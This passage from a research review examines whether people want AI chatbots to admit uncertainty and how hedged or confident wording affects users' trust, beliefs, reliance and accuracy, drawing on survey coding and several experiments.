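### Who mentioned it, and who said nothing

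Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also used regressions to compare groups while holding the other characteristics in the model constant. People with a graduate or professional degree were 11.9 percentage points more likely than others to ask for prudence, and people from Germanic Europe were 21.4 points more likely. (In the full results in the appendix, these figures are 11 and 24 points.) The researchers suggest that a German scepticism about machines might explain the regional difference.

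Requests for AI to admit uncertainty were coded under both Prudence and Interpretability. If they explained the greater interest in prudence among Germans and graduates, both groups should also score higher on Interpretability. The Interpretability estimate is 1 point for Germanic Europe (95% confidence interval −12 to 13) and 9 points for graduates (−14 to 32), though the interval for graduates is too wide to be conclusive. This check is rough because the two regressions use different comparison groups, but it gives no clear evidence that either group is especially keen for AI to admit uncertainty. Graduates were also 6.8 points more likely to ask for a diversity of perspectives, so part of their interest in prudence was probably an interest in hearing several viewpoints.

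The researchers had no hypotheses in advance and regressed 13 values on a long list of characteristics, so some differences would have appeared by chance. They also used the same replies to choose which characteristics to keep and to estimate their effects, which makes chance patterns look more reliable than they are. They present the results as ideas for later studies to test.

The coder found no mention of prudence in 1,224 of the 1,500 replies, including most replies from every group. She also found nobody who asked for the opposite, so there is no evidence that these people oppose it. In such short replies, people were more likely to mention whatever had been in the news or had recently annoyed them. Some may have left out qualities they took for granted. Others may never have thought about prudence but would have agreed at once that it mattered if somebody had raised it.

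In the ValueCompass survey, Shen and colleagues had 72 people rate all 49 values in two scenarios each. Respondents strongly agreed that AI should be prudent in more than 60% of their responses, whereas only 18% of PRISM participants brought up something similar themselves. The samples differ, but the form of the question is probably the main reason for the gap. Agreeing with an item takes no effort, and "strongly agree" was the most common response for 28 of the 49 values. The ValueCompass figure measures how often people accept prudence when someone suggests it, while the PRISM figure measures how many think of it unprompted. Neither isolates admitted uncertainty, since the survey item was about analysing information critically.

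A later version of the survey, in *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), also included open questions. The paper collected responses from 112 people in seven countries and counted the priorities that emerged: fairness (27 mentions), trustworthiness (19), accuracy (10), transparency (8) and a few others. A wish for AI to admit uncertainty could fall under trustworthiness, accuracy or transparency. This version of the survey covers 56 of Schwartz's values but omits those added for AI, so a coder using its list could choose neither Prudent nor Interpretability.

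Opposition to hedging, like support for it, can be hidden under other codes. No answer was coded −1 under Prudent, but that doesn't prove that all 1,500 participants were happy with hedges. Some complained that AI answers were "watered down", and one objected strongly to warnings and refusals. Those complaints were coded under Social Order, which the researchers had adapted to cover safety guardrails. A complaint about reading "I may be wrong, please consult a professional" could easily have been coded there too.

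Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 randomly chosen PRISM conversations to compare the stated wish for truth with what happened in practice, spending up to 30 minutes on each factual claim. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, emotions, politics or morals. Of the 12 responses with factual claims, 9 contained at least one error, typically a plausible one such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. Participants twice picked the answer with the most mistakes.

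Two cases are too few to estimate how often people do this. The researchers also didn't record whether the chosen answers sounded more certain than the alternatives, so the cases can't be attributed to a preference for confidence. People's prior knowledge made a large difference. An expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until it invented something, while someone who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines dismissed correct answers as propaganda. An admission of uncertainty might have helped a participant who couldn't spot the errors, but the comics expert would have learned little from it.

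### Two other ways to label values

ValueCompass codes are single words or short phrases that apply in every situation. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) think such words are too vague to guide a model and propose "values cards" instead. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI should respond to a particular message, such as a request for advice about an abortion, and helps them work out what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. One criterion from these interviews was whether the AI can encourage the person to make their own choice "without imposing any other agenda". Participants then judge which of two cards is wiser in that situation.

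A card about epistemic humility (awareness of the limits of one's knowledge) would have to state when it applies. Maria, who asked a chatbot whether she could drink grapefruit juice with her cholesterol drug, might get a card about stating doubts clearly when acting on the answer could harm someone. That wouldn't imply that she wants hedges in a recipe. This approach fits what Warren and colleagues found when they asked about ten topics separately, and it would keep conditions that are lost when an answer is reduced to a single code.

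The method may miss some people's wish for AI systems to admit uncertainty, because Klingefjord and colleagues count something as a value only if it matters to the person beyond its usefulness for the choice at hand. When someone is choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a friend, for example, wanting intimacy counts as a value but wanting a place that is open doesn't. If Maria wants an AI system to admit uncertainty because she thinks an honest adviser owes her that, her wish counts. It may not count if she only wants to know which answers to check with a pharmacist, and many people probably want admitted uncertainty for practical reasons like this. The trial, with 500 Americans, used three deliberately divisive prompts, so it wasn't meant to show how many people want AI systems to admit doubt about factual answers.

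Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic drew their labels from the conversations instead of using a fixed codebook. In *Values in the Wild*, they had Claude read a large sample of its own conversations with users from one week in February 2025 and name the values it found. This produced 3,307 labels for values in the model's answers, including "epistemic humility", the kind of separate category that the PRISM coding lacked.

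The label, however, describes what Claude did, not what its users wanted. Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a summary for general readers, treats it as a sign that Claude's training in honesty had worked. Claude tended to state such principles openly when it was resisting or recasting a user's values, which is hardly evidence that the user had asked for those principles. The researchers also labeled users' values, but only explicit ones, and found none in 54.9% of conversations. The ten most common user values, led by authenticity (3.8%) and efficiency (2.6%), don't include humility or anything close to it.

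The sample is also poorly suited to studying doubts about facts. Huang and colleagues were interested in value judgments, so they removed conversations that relied mainly on facts and kept 308,210 of 700,000. They would have removed a conversation in which a user asked about the symptoms of diabetes and wanted to know how sure Claude was.

Thousands of labels create the opposite problem to ValueCompass. Three quarters of the labels each occur less than 0.04% of the time, and an answer that admits a doubt might be labelled "epistemic humility" in one conversation and "intellectual honesty" or "transparency" in the next. An analyst would have to decide which labels to combine, and some, like transparency, cover much more than uncertainty. Claude was also labelling its own answers, which may have biased it towards finding the principles it was trained on, although human reviewers who checked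 a sample thought its labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time.

### A code for admitted uncertainty

PRISM's replies are public, so it would be possible to go back and count the wish directly. The code could read:

The code "Admits uncertainty" records whether a respondent wants the AI to signal, with a phrase, a number or a declined answer, that its own answer may be wrong or that it does not know. Coders enter 1 if the respondent wants such signals, −1 if the respondent wants the AI to leave them out, and 0 if the respondent wants them only in some situations or the wish is unclear. They leave the code blank if the respondent does not raise the subject. Requests for accuracy, sources, plain language, clarifying questions, several viewpoints, neutrality or refusals on safety grounds do not count. Coders copy out the words that justify the code and note any situation the respondent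 names.

Three invented replies show how it would differ from the original coding.

| Reply | Likely original codes | New code |
|---|---|---|
| "Stick to the facts. If you're guessing, tell me." | Truthful 1, Interpretability 1, Prudent 1 | 1 |
| "Explain things simply, and ask me if my question isn't clear." | Interpretability 1, Prudent 1 | blank |
| "Stop telling me you might be wrong and just answer, except about medicines, where I want the warning." | Interpretability 0, Prudent 0 | 0, "wanted for medicines" |

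The first reply is easy to code. The second has both of the original codes but doesn't mention uncertainty, so a count of replies with both codes would wrongly include it. In the third, the 0 alone would make the person look undecided when they know exactly what they want, and the note about medicines is the useful part.

Real replies will be harder to code. One PRISM participant wanted the AI, when it can't find definite facts, to say that what follows is controversial or "just an opinion". This reply should be coded 1 because the participant asked for the warning when facts are missing. If the participant had only asked the AI to label opinions as opinions, the value should stay blank, because one can be quite sure that something is a matter of opinion. Coders need to agree on written rules for such cases before they start.

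They should also calculate kappa for this code alone and report the four cells behind it. If the wish is rare, kappa can be low even when coders seldom differ. Suppose two coders each mark 5 replies in 100, and 2 of those are the same. They agree on 94% of the replies, but chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.37. It is then better for both coders to read every reply and discuss each one that only one of them marked. At 40 words each, the 1,500 replies total about 60,000 words, or a few days' work.

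## Testing how expressed confidence changes trust and perceived accuracy

Maria's two answers about grapefruit juice contradicted each other, so we can't tell from her choice whether she liked the confident tone or simply believed the claim. A researcher can test the effect of tone by presenting the same claim with and without a hedge. One group might read, "Grapefruit juice raises the level of simvastatin in your blood", and another, "I'm not sure, but grapefruit juice raises the level of simvastatin in your blood". If the researcher assigns people to the groups at random, and the groups' ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the hedge caused the difference.

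### Changing the confidence and nothing else

Keeping the claim fixed is hard because a language model that rewrites an answer to sound less sure may also change the reasoning. Steyvers and colleagues had GPT-3.5 explain why two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. The long, unsure version included the argument that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Readers who doubted that answer may have been reacting to the bad physics. The team also tested bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", which avoid this problem but are unlike a normal chatbot reply. Writing the hedge by hand and adding it to an otherwise identical answer is safer.

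The experiment also needs both right and wrong answers in each tone, confident and hedged. With only right answers, researchers can't tell whether a confident tone makes people more willing to accept errors. They can assign hedges at random, as Kim and colleagues did, to isolate the effect of the wording, or put them mainly on wrong answers to test whether people can use them to spot errors.

A control group should see the answer with no confidence signal. Suppose people give confident answers an average trust rating of 3.8 and hedged answers 3.5. If the answer with no signal also gets 3.8, the hedge lowered trust and the confident wording had no effect. If it gets 3.5, the confident wording raised trust and the hedge had no effect. A developer deciding whether to add hedges to a chatbot needs to know which is true.

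Researchers also choose whether each person sees one version or several. People who see only one are unlikely to guess that the study is about tone. But some people rate everything generously and others harshly, which makes small effects hard to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs about 16/*d*² people in each of two groups. For *d* = 0.16, that is 625 per group, or 1,250 in all. If everyone rates both versions, and the two ratings correlate at 0.5, about 8/*d*² people are enough, or roughly 310 in all. But people who see both versions can notice what changed and give the ratings they think the researcher wants.

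Finally, researchers can ask for ratings before and after people learn whether the answer was right. The early ratings show the effect of the wording when people have little other information, and the later ones show whether the wording still matters once people can judge the chatbot by its results.

### One screenshot, 5,151 people

Warren and colleagues combined most of these features in an experiment in June 2025. Like their survey respondents, the 5,151 participants were monthly AI users from YouGov's American panel. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation on a phone for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block, or gave the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the snake plant every day or a starting dose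 of labetalol five times too high.

The control group saw only the answer. The other five groups also saw either a confidence label, a confidence bubble, a confidence percentage, source icons alone, or source icons with a comment that expressed confidence or doubt. People in these five groups, except those who saw source icons alone, were randomly shown either high or low confidence.

The 4,107 people who saw a confidence signal rated high-confidence answers 3.77 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62, on a five-point scale where 3 meant "partially accurate" and 4 "mostly accurate". The gap is about a sixth of a standard deviation, which means a random person who saw high confidence would give a higher rating than a random person who saw low confidence about 55% of the time, ignoring ties. Since even low-confidence answers scored close to "mostly accurate", people evidently didn't take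 low confidence to mean the answer was probably wrong.

The confidence signal changed people's ratings as much as actual correctness did. The same people rated correct answers 3.77 on average and wrong ones 3.62. The analysis found no interaction between the signal and correctness, so their effects roughly add up. A wrong answer marked as high confidence would therefore seem about as accurate as a right answer marked as low confidence.

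The format of the signal mattered less. Before people knew the truth, plain labels produced the most trust and percentages the least (*d* = 0.13), but no format differed significantly from the control. These comparisons can easily mislead because each format's average mixes high and low signals. If a "high confidence" label raised trust by 0.1 and a "low confidence" label lowered it by 0.1, labels would seem to have no effect. The researchers compared high with low signals but left the control group out of that analysis, so it can't show whether the low signals lowered ratings or the high ones raised them.

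Some of the materials also varied in more than confidence. One high-confidence version began "Plant experts agree", which makes a claim about the evidence as well as expressing confidence. A low-confidence version of the physics answer warned of possible disagreement "in the math world", which doesn't suit an answer about Newton's second law. Even in the control group, the medical answers, both right and wrong, included a caution to consult a health professional.

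That advice may help explain why people trusted the medical answer less than the gardening one (*d* = 0.25). Warren and colleagues also suggest that confidence signals had weaker effects on medical answers, but their accuracy ratings showed no significant interaction between topic and expressed confidence. With only one question per topic, they couldn't separate people's attitudes to medicine from their reactions to the question about labetalol.

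### After people learn the truth

On the next screen, participants learned whether the chatbot had been right. After that, the type of signal no longer had a detectable effect on trust, but correctness had a very large one (*d* = 1.94). About 91% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had seen a right answer would trust the chatbot more than a randomly chosen person who had seen a wrong one. Among those who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one.

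People's intention to use the chatbot followed the same pattern, averaging 3.58 out of 5 after a right answer and 1.76 after a wrong one. The type of signal had no detectable effect.

The design probably exaggerated the effect of correctness. The later questions began with a reminder of whether the answer was correct, and people had seen only that one answer from the chatbot. Someone who sees a chatbot make its first mistake in 50 answers would probably react less strongly. In everyday use, people are also rarely told immediately and reliably whether an answer is correct.

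Across right and wrong answers, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence signals and 0.41 after low-confidence ones. It fell in both cases because wrong answers lowered trust more than right answers raised it. Warren and colleagues connect the result to algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, and suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly.

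A simpler explanation is that high-confidence signals raised people's initial trust in the chatbot, and this extra trust disappeared once they learned of the error. For example, trust might average 3.25 after a high-confidence signal and 3.10 after a low-confidence one, then fall to 1.75 in both groups. The drop would be larger in the high-confidence group (1.50 versus 1.35), even though people hadn't penalized the chatbot for overconfidence. If they had, *final* trust would be lower after a confident error than after a hedged one, but the published analysis compares changes in trust.

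A head start alone should produce the same gap after right and wrong answers. The gap differed (*p* = 0.025), so there may also be a penalty for confident errors. If so, it is tiny, because this interaction explains only about 0.1% of the variation in how much trust changed. The limits of the scale could also have caused the difference, since people who start higher have further to fall. Warren and colleagues stress that trust dropped more after confident wrong answers than after unconfident right ones, but right answers generally raised trust, so that comparison is weak evidence about the effect of confidence.

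The experiment may have understated the effect of confidence signals, because participants didn't have to act on the answers, for example by watering a plant or filling a prescription, and so had little reason to study the signals. It could also have overstated the effect, because participants had to look at the screenshot for 30 seconds, while a hurried user might not notice a small label at all.

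Four of the six authors worked on the study while at Meta, and one of them now works at OpenAI. Participants could qualify for the study by having used Meta's chatbot, among others. The paper credits European and Danish research funders. Chatbot companies have a commercial interest in how labels affect trust, and a finding that labels do little would suit a company that preferred not to add them. However, the design's weaknesses are visible in the paper, and all of them can be explained without a commercial motive. A replication by a team without such ties would still be valuable, especially if each participant saw many answers.

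### Confidence in human advisers

In 2004, Price and Stone described a "confidence heuristic", by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) applied the idea to language models, warning that people would believe a model's wrong answers if they were stated confidently. This was an assumption carried over from research on people, but Warren and colleagues' early ratings fit it.

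Trusting confident advisers is reasonable if they are right more often, and people seem to rely on confidence less when they can check accuracy. Sah and colleagues (2013) found that confidence helped accurate advisers, while confident but inaccurate advisers received low credibility ratings. When feedback about accuracy was unavailable or costly, confident advisers were more influential whether or not they were right. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) similarly reports that people trusted accurate advisers when they had feedback, and advisers who confidently agreed with them when they didn't.

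Maria gets no feedback about the juice, so for users like her, the ratings people gave before learning the truth are the better guide, even though they show much smaller effects.

People's reactions also depend on how an adviser expresses uncertainty. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants to test whether people object to uncertain advisers or to uncertain advice (*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, 2018). Participants judged advisers who were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones, but they didn't penalise advisers for giving a range, stating a probability or calling one outcome more likely than another. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was a confident-sounding adviser who added "probably". When participants had to choose between two advisers, most preferred the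 one whose advice included uncertainty.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, then tested whether people also follow uncertain advice. Most of their 12 studies used forecasts from a statistical model, which makes them more relevant to AI. For example, participants predicted the total points in a football game, then saw the model's best guess. One group read only that the model predicted 45 points, while another also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people were more likely to choose the model's forecast over their own when it came with a range, although not every difference was statistically significant. One possible reason is that people whose guess fell outside the range could see that their guess was unreasonable.

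These results may differ from the low trust in percentages among Warren and colleagues' participants because the predictions were of a different kind. A range around a best guess shows how much a football score can vary, and people already know that nobody can predict it exactly. When a chatbot displays 30% under a drug dose, it tells users that its answer is probably wrong, even though a pharmacist would know the right one. Research on forecasts may therefore be a better guide to how people will receive an AI's sales projections than to how they will receive its medical facts.

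People also differ in how they interpret confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation was very certain. Advisers who made several predictions could also seem more expert by varying their confidence, even if their average confidence was lower. A chatbot might likewise seem more expert if it expressed more confidence in some answers than in others, but an experiment that shows each person only one screenshot can't detect this.

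### Competence and honesty

When a chatbot says "I'm not sure," someone may decide that it is less knowledgeable but more honest than they had thought. A single trust score could hide both reactions, as in these invented ratings.

| Average rating (1–5) | Confident answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Honesty | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| **Combined trust score** | **3.6** | **3.6** |

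A researcher who reported only the combined score would conclude that the hedge had no effect. Warren and colleagues asked how much people would trust "the responses" from the chatbot. Respondents could easily take this as a question about accuracy, and their answers would then reflect a loss of perceived competence more than a gain in perceived honesty.

Some questionnaires measure an adviser's perceived expertise and integrity separately. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), a study of course-scheduling advice, used one called the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory. For expertise, respondents rate how competent, qualified and experienced the adviser seemed, and for integrity, how sincere, honest and fair. A third group of items covers benevolence.

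There is little evidence so far that hedges raise perceived trustworthiness while lowering perceived expertise, and it comes from small samples. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) measured the two qualities separately, but studied corrections instead of hedges. A chatbot named Drew made an error, then either corrected itself or was corrected by an expert chatbot or a web page. The 102 participants rated Drew higher on both qualities when it corrected itself, and some took the correction as a sign of honesty. This result may not apply to hedges, because a chatbot that corrects itself eventually gives the right answer, while one that hedges may never do so.

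If people think a chatbot is more honest when it sometimes hedges, they should trust its unhedged answers more. An experiment could test this by showing one group several answers from a chatbot that sometimes hedges and another group several answers from one that never does, then comparing how much each group trusts the same unhedged answer. Measuring trust only in hedged answers would capture the loss of trust from hedging but miss this gain.

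Researchers should also ask people how sure they are of their own conclusions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* reports that a single confidence bar lowered people's confidence in their final answers from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale, and that separate scores for each argument lowered it to 3.96. People's confidence in the model's response didn't differ in the same way, so a questionnaire about the system alone would have missed the effect.

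### How confident wording changes beliefs

A person can distrust a chatbot and still believe what it wrote, so Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured beliefs directly in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. Their 304 American participants each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. For each one, they set a slider between 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) and 100 (certainly true, or complete agreement), read an AI's answer, and then set the slider again.

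The researchers calculated how far each person had moved towards the AI's position:

belief shift = *a* × (final rating − initial rating)

Here *a* is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. Suppose someone starts at 70, the AI writes that the claim is false, and they move to 55. The shift is −1 × (55 − 70) = 15, although they still think the claim is more likely true than false. If they had moved to 40, the shift would have been 30 and they would also have switched sides. Recording only switches would miss the move from 70 to 55.

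Each person saw answers in three tones. Low-confidence answers contained hedges such as "I'm not sure", high-confidence ones contained words such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence ones contained neither. The average shift was 10.6 points for low confidence, 15.6 for medium and 13.2 for high. Compared with low-confidence answers, medium-confidence answers also made people more likely to switch sides, but high-confidence answers had no detectable effect on switching.

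The medium tone had no hedges or emphatic words, so it works much like a control with no confidence signal. Leaving out the hedge seems to have mattered more than adding emphasis. People who seem drawn to confidence may therefore mostly be reluctant to follow hedged answers. Wu and colleagues compared the medium and high tones with the low tone but not with each other, so they didn't establish that emphatic wording persuades less than plain wording.

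In the factual task, the AI was always right, though participants didn't know this. Overall, its answers raised the share of people who took the correct side from 63% to 80%. Because the AI was right, a hedge that made people move less towards its position also made them move less towards the truth. The same hedge on a wrong answer might have protected them, but the experiment couldn't test this because it included no wrong answers.

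Across both tasks, people moved *away* from the AI's position in 22.7% of trials with hedged answers, compared with 17.6% of trials with a medium tone. Some had misread which side the AI was on. People made this mistake in about a tenth of all trials, and hedges didn't make it noticeably more common.

### What models know and what people think they know

Lower trust in hedged answers is useful only if it helps people tell wrong answers from right ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well 301 Americans could do this by asking each of them to estimate, for each of 40 questions, the probability that an AI had answered correctly. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old.

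Their main measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a person assigns confidence scores of 90% and 60% to two right answers, and 70% and 40% to two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher score in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1.

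People who read the models' ordinary explanations distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of only about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities achieved 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey.

People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right, and people used to easier questions could reasonably have expected more.

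In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People judged answers that began "I am not sure" much less likely to be correct than those that began "I am somewhat sure", and rated these lower than answers that began "I am sure". This held for all three models. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence but did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Tests of hedging should therefore keep answer length constant, because a long, cautious explanation could raise confidence by its length while its wording lowers it.

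Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings from cases where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model had given a low probability. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But nobody had used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the result doesn't show how people would respond once they learned that its hedges were informative.

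*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that the benefit depends heavily on where the hedges go. In one experiment, 210 people read messages from a worker placing puzzle pieces according to another player's instructions, and judged whether the placements were correct. They were more accurate when hedges marked the wrong placements than when the messages were generic. But the researchers had used the correct solution to decide where those hedges went. For a further 42 people, the model's own uncertainty determined which messages were hedged. This produced about as many hedges, but many were in the wrong messages, and participants didn't show a similar improvement.

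Newer models still have trouble identifying their own errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that AUCs for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, not much better than those of the older models in Steyvers and colleagues' study. In one of its examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding more than half of its correct ones.

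Even well-placed hedges may not improve people's decisions. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and these matched the model's 82% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants recognise doubtful answers but didn't make their own answers more accurate. They often had no better answer to give. When they chose a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

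## Testing whether people act on an admission of uncertainty

Someone who rates a hedged answer as doubtful may still act on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of overreliance in which a programmer accepts AI-written code with a security hole. To test whether hedges change behaviour, researchers have to record what people do with an AI system's answers and know which answers were right.

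### Agreement, switching, checking and accuracy

The simplest measure is how often people agree with the system's answers, although people can reach those answers unaided. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a group that never saw the AI system's answers still matched 58% of them.

Researchers can measure reliance more closely by asking people for an answer both before and after they see the system's advice. Suppose Maria answers 100 yes-or-no questions about medicines, and her first answers match the system's on 60. After seeing the system's answers, she switches on 30 of the other 40. Her final answers agree with the system's 90% of the time, but her switch fraction, a measure described in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), is 30/40, or 75%. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) counts reliance only when the person and the system disagree, because when they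 recommend the same thing, nobody can tell which recommendation the person followed.

The 40 disagreements also show whether Maria switched at the right times. Say the system was right in 28 of them and Maria in 12, and she switched in 24 of the 28 and 6 of the 12. She accepted 86% of the good corrections but kept only 50% of her own right answers. If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved toward the advice divided by how far the advice was from their first answer. Someone who guesses 10, reads 20 and settles on 16 gives the advice a weight of 0.6.

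Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used this kind of before-and-after design. One drawback is that it makes people think first, which many chatbot users don't do. It also makes little sense for questions people can't answer unaided, which is why Kim and colleagues didn't use it.

A study that relies on people's own reports will probably overstate how much they check an AI system's answers. In the same experiment, participants clicked a link in the AI system's answer on 31% to 35% of questions, depending on the group, but they reported basing their own answer on their reading of the linked sources on 64% to 72% of questions. Some of them had read only the titles.

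Final accuracy is the share of people's final answers that are right. It comes closest to what a user cares about, but it also depends on how often the system is right and how easily people can find the truth elsewhere.

### How agreement can fall while accuracy stays the same

In a hypothetical test, a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 right. One group of people sees the answers without hedges, and another sees the same answers with a hedge on each.

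| | Without hedges | With hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Agreement | 80% | 70% |
| Underreliance (right answers rejected) | 10% | 20% |
| Overreliance (wrong answers accepted) | 70% | 60% |
| Final accuracy | 45 + 15 = 60% | 40 + 20 = 60% |

On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. The first group gains 15 right answers this way and the second gains 20, but the second also rejects 5 more right answers than the first. The hedges made people more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

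The general rule for yes-or-no questions is:

change in accuracy = (share of answers that are wrong × fall in overreliance) − (share that are right × rise in underreliance)

In the table, that is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 points. If the system had been right on 80 questions instead of 50, and people had reacted in the same way, the result would be 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 points. The better the system, the more precisely a hedge has to single out its errors to be worth having. (The rule counts both errors equally, although accepting a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than doubting a right one.)

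Cohen, Feng and colleagues reported a similar result in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). They gave 80 people ten questions each from the logic section of the American law-school admission test, along with answers from an AI system that got six right. The 20 people who saw only the system's answer accepted 62.5% of the right answers and replaced 27.5% of the wrong ones with the correct solution. Another 20, who also saw the probability the system gave to each option, accepted 55% of the right answers and corrected 35% of the wrong ones. Both rates moved by 7.5 points, but because there were more right answers than wrong ones, accuracy fell from 48.5% to 47%. With groups this small, the shifts could easily be chance, but the arithmetic is the same as in the invented table.

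A third group read explanations written by ChatGPT-5. They accepted 89% of its right answers, corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones and reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with the system's own 60%. On a logic question, a reader can follow the argument and find the flaw, which they can't do with a percentage alone. The explanations gave no such advantage on visual puzzles, where readers corrected only 16% of the errors.

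### The starting point: 404 people and eight medical questions

Kim and colleagues ran the best-known test of hedges in September 2023. They chose questions that most people couldn't answer and that a search engine wouldn't answer immediately. The replies came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of them were wrong. The 404 American participants could also use any other source.

One group saw the replies unchanged. For two other groups, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" in a random half of the replies with a hedge, using a first-person hedge for one group and an impersonal hedge for the other. A fourth group had no AI system. The figures below are the paper's model-based estimates.

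| | No AI | No hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Confidence in its answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Desire to use it (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |
| Final accuracy | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |

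Compared with the group without hedges, first-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 points, raised accuracy by 9 points and reduced confidence, all statistically significant differences. Impersonal hedges changed all three measures in the same directions by about half as much, but not significantly. The direct comparison between the two wordings found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't prove that first-person wording works better.

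*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, the 2026 study of puzzle moves, summarises the result of this experiment in its literature review as lower confidence and acceptance without better accuracy. That is wrong for first-person hedges, where accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%, but it fits the impersonal hedges. It also fits a second comparison in the original paper, between hedged and unhedged answers seen by the same people. In the first-person group, participants were right on 75.7% of questions with a hedge and 73.6% of those without, which isn't a significant difference.

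People who saw first-person hedges did almost as well on the answers without hedges, possibly because the repeated hedges made them more careful with the whole system. When an unhedged answer was wrong, they got the question right 44% of the time, against 33% in the group that never saw a hedge. Impersonal hedges seem to have helped mainly on the answers that contained them. People who saw them did no better than the no-hedge group on unhedged wrong answers (33%) but much better on hedged ones (48%). They also agreed with unhedged answers slightly more often than the no-hedge group did (85% against 81%), as one would expect if an occasional hedge makes plain statements more believable. Kim and colleagues didn't set out to test either pattern, so both would need to be tested in a new experiment.

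Almost all of the gain from first-person hedges came from wrong answers. Overreliance, the share of wrong answers that participants accepted, fell from 67% to 52%, while underreliance hardly changed. The system was wrong half the time, and people with no AI system scored highest of all, so the hedges mainly reduced the harm from using it.

The hedges also led some people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants ran their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Just over half of those who saw hedges thought the system hedged because it had failed to find or understand a good answer. A few suspected it was avoiding liability or trying to seem thoughtful. People who believe that have little reason to check the answer.

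First-person hedges improved people's accuracy the most, but they also lowered people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91. One participant called it "very non-committal". Beliefs about the system's ability, benevolence and integrity barely differed between groups. If a company had chosen its wording by asking people which version they would rather use, it would have rejected the one that made them more accurate.

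The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. The answers that expressed doubt also dropped the direct "Yes" or "No", which may explain some of the fall in agreement. The researchers also excluded 252 of the 656 people who finished, following rules they had set in advance, and the remaining participants may be unusually attentive.

### Experiments since then

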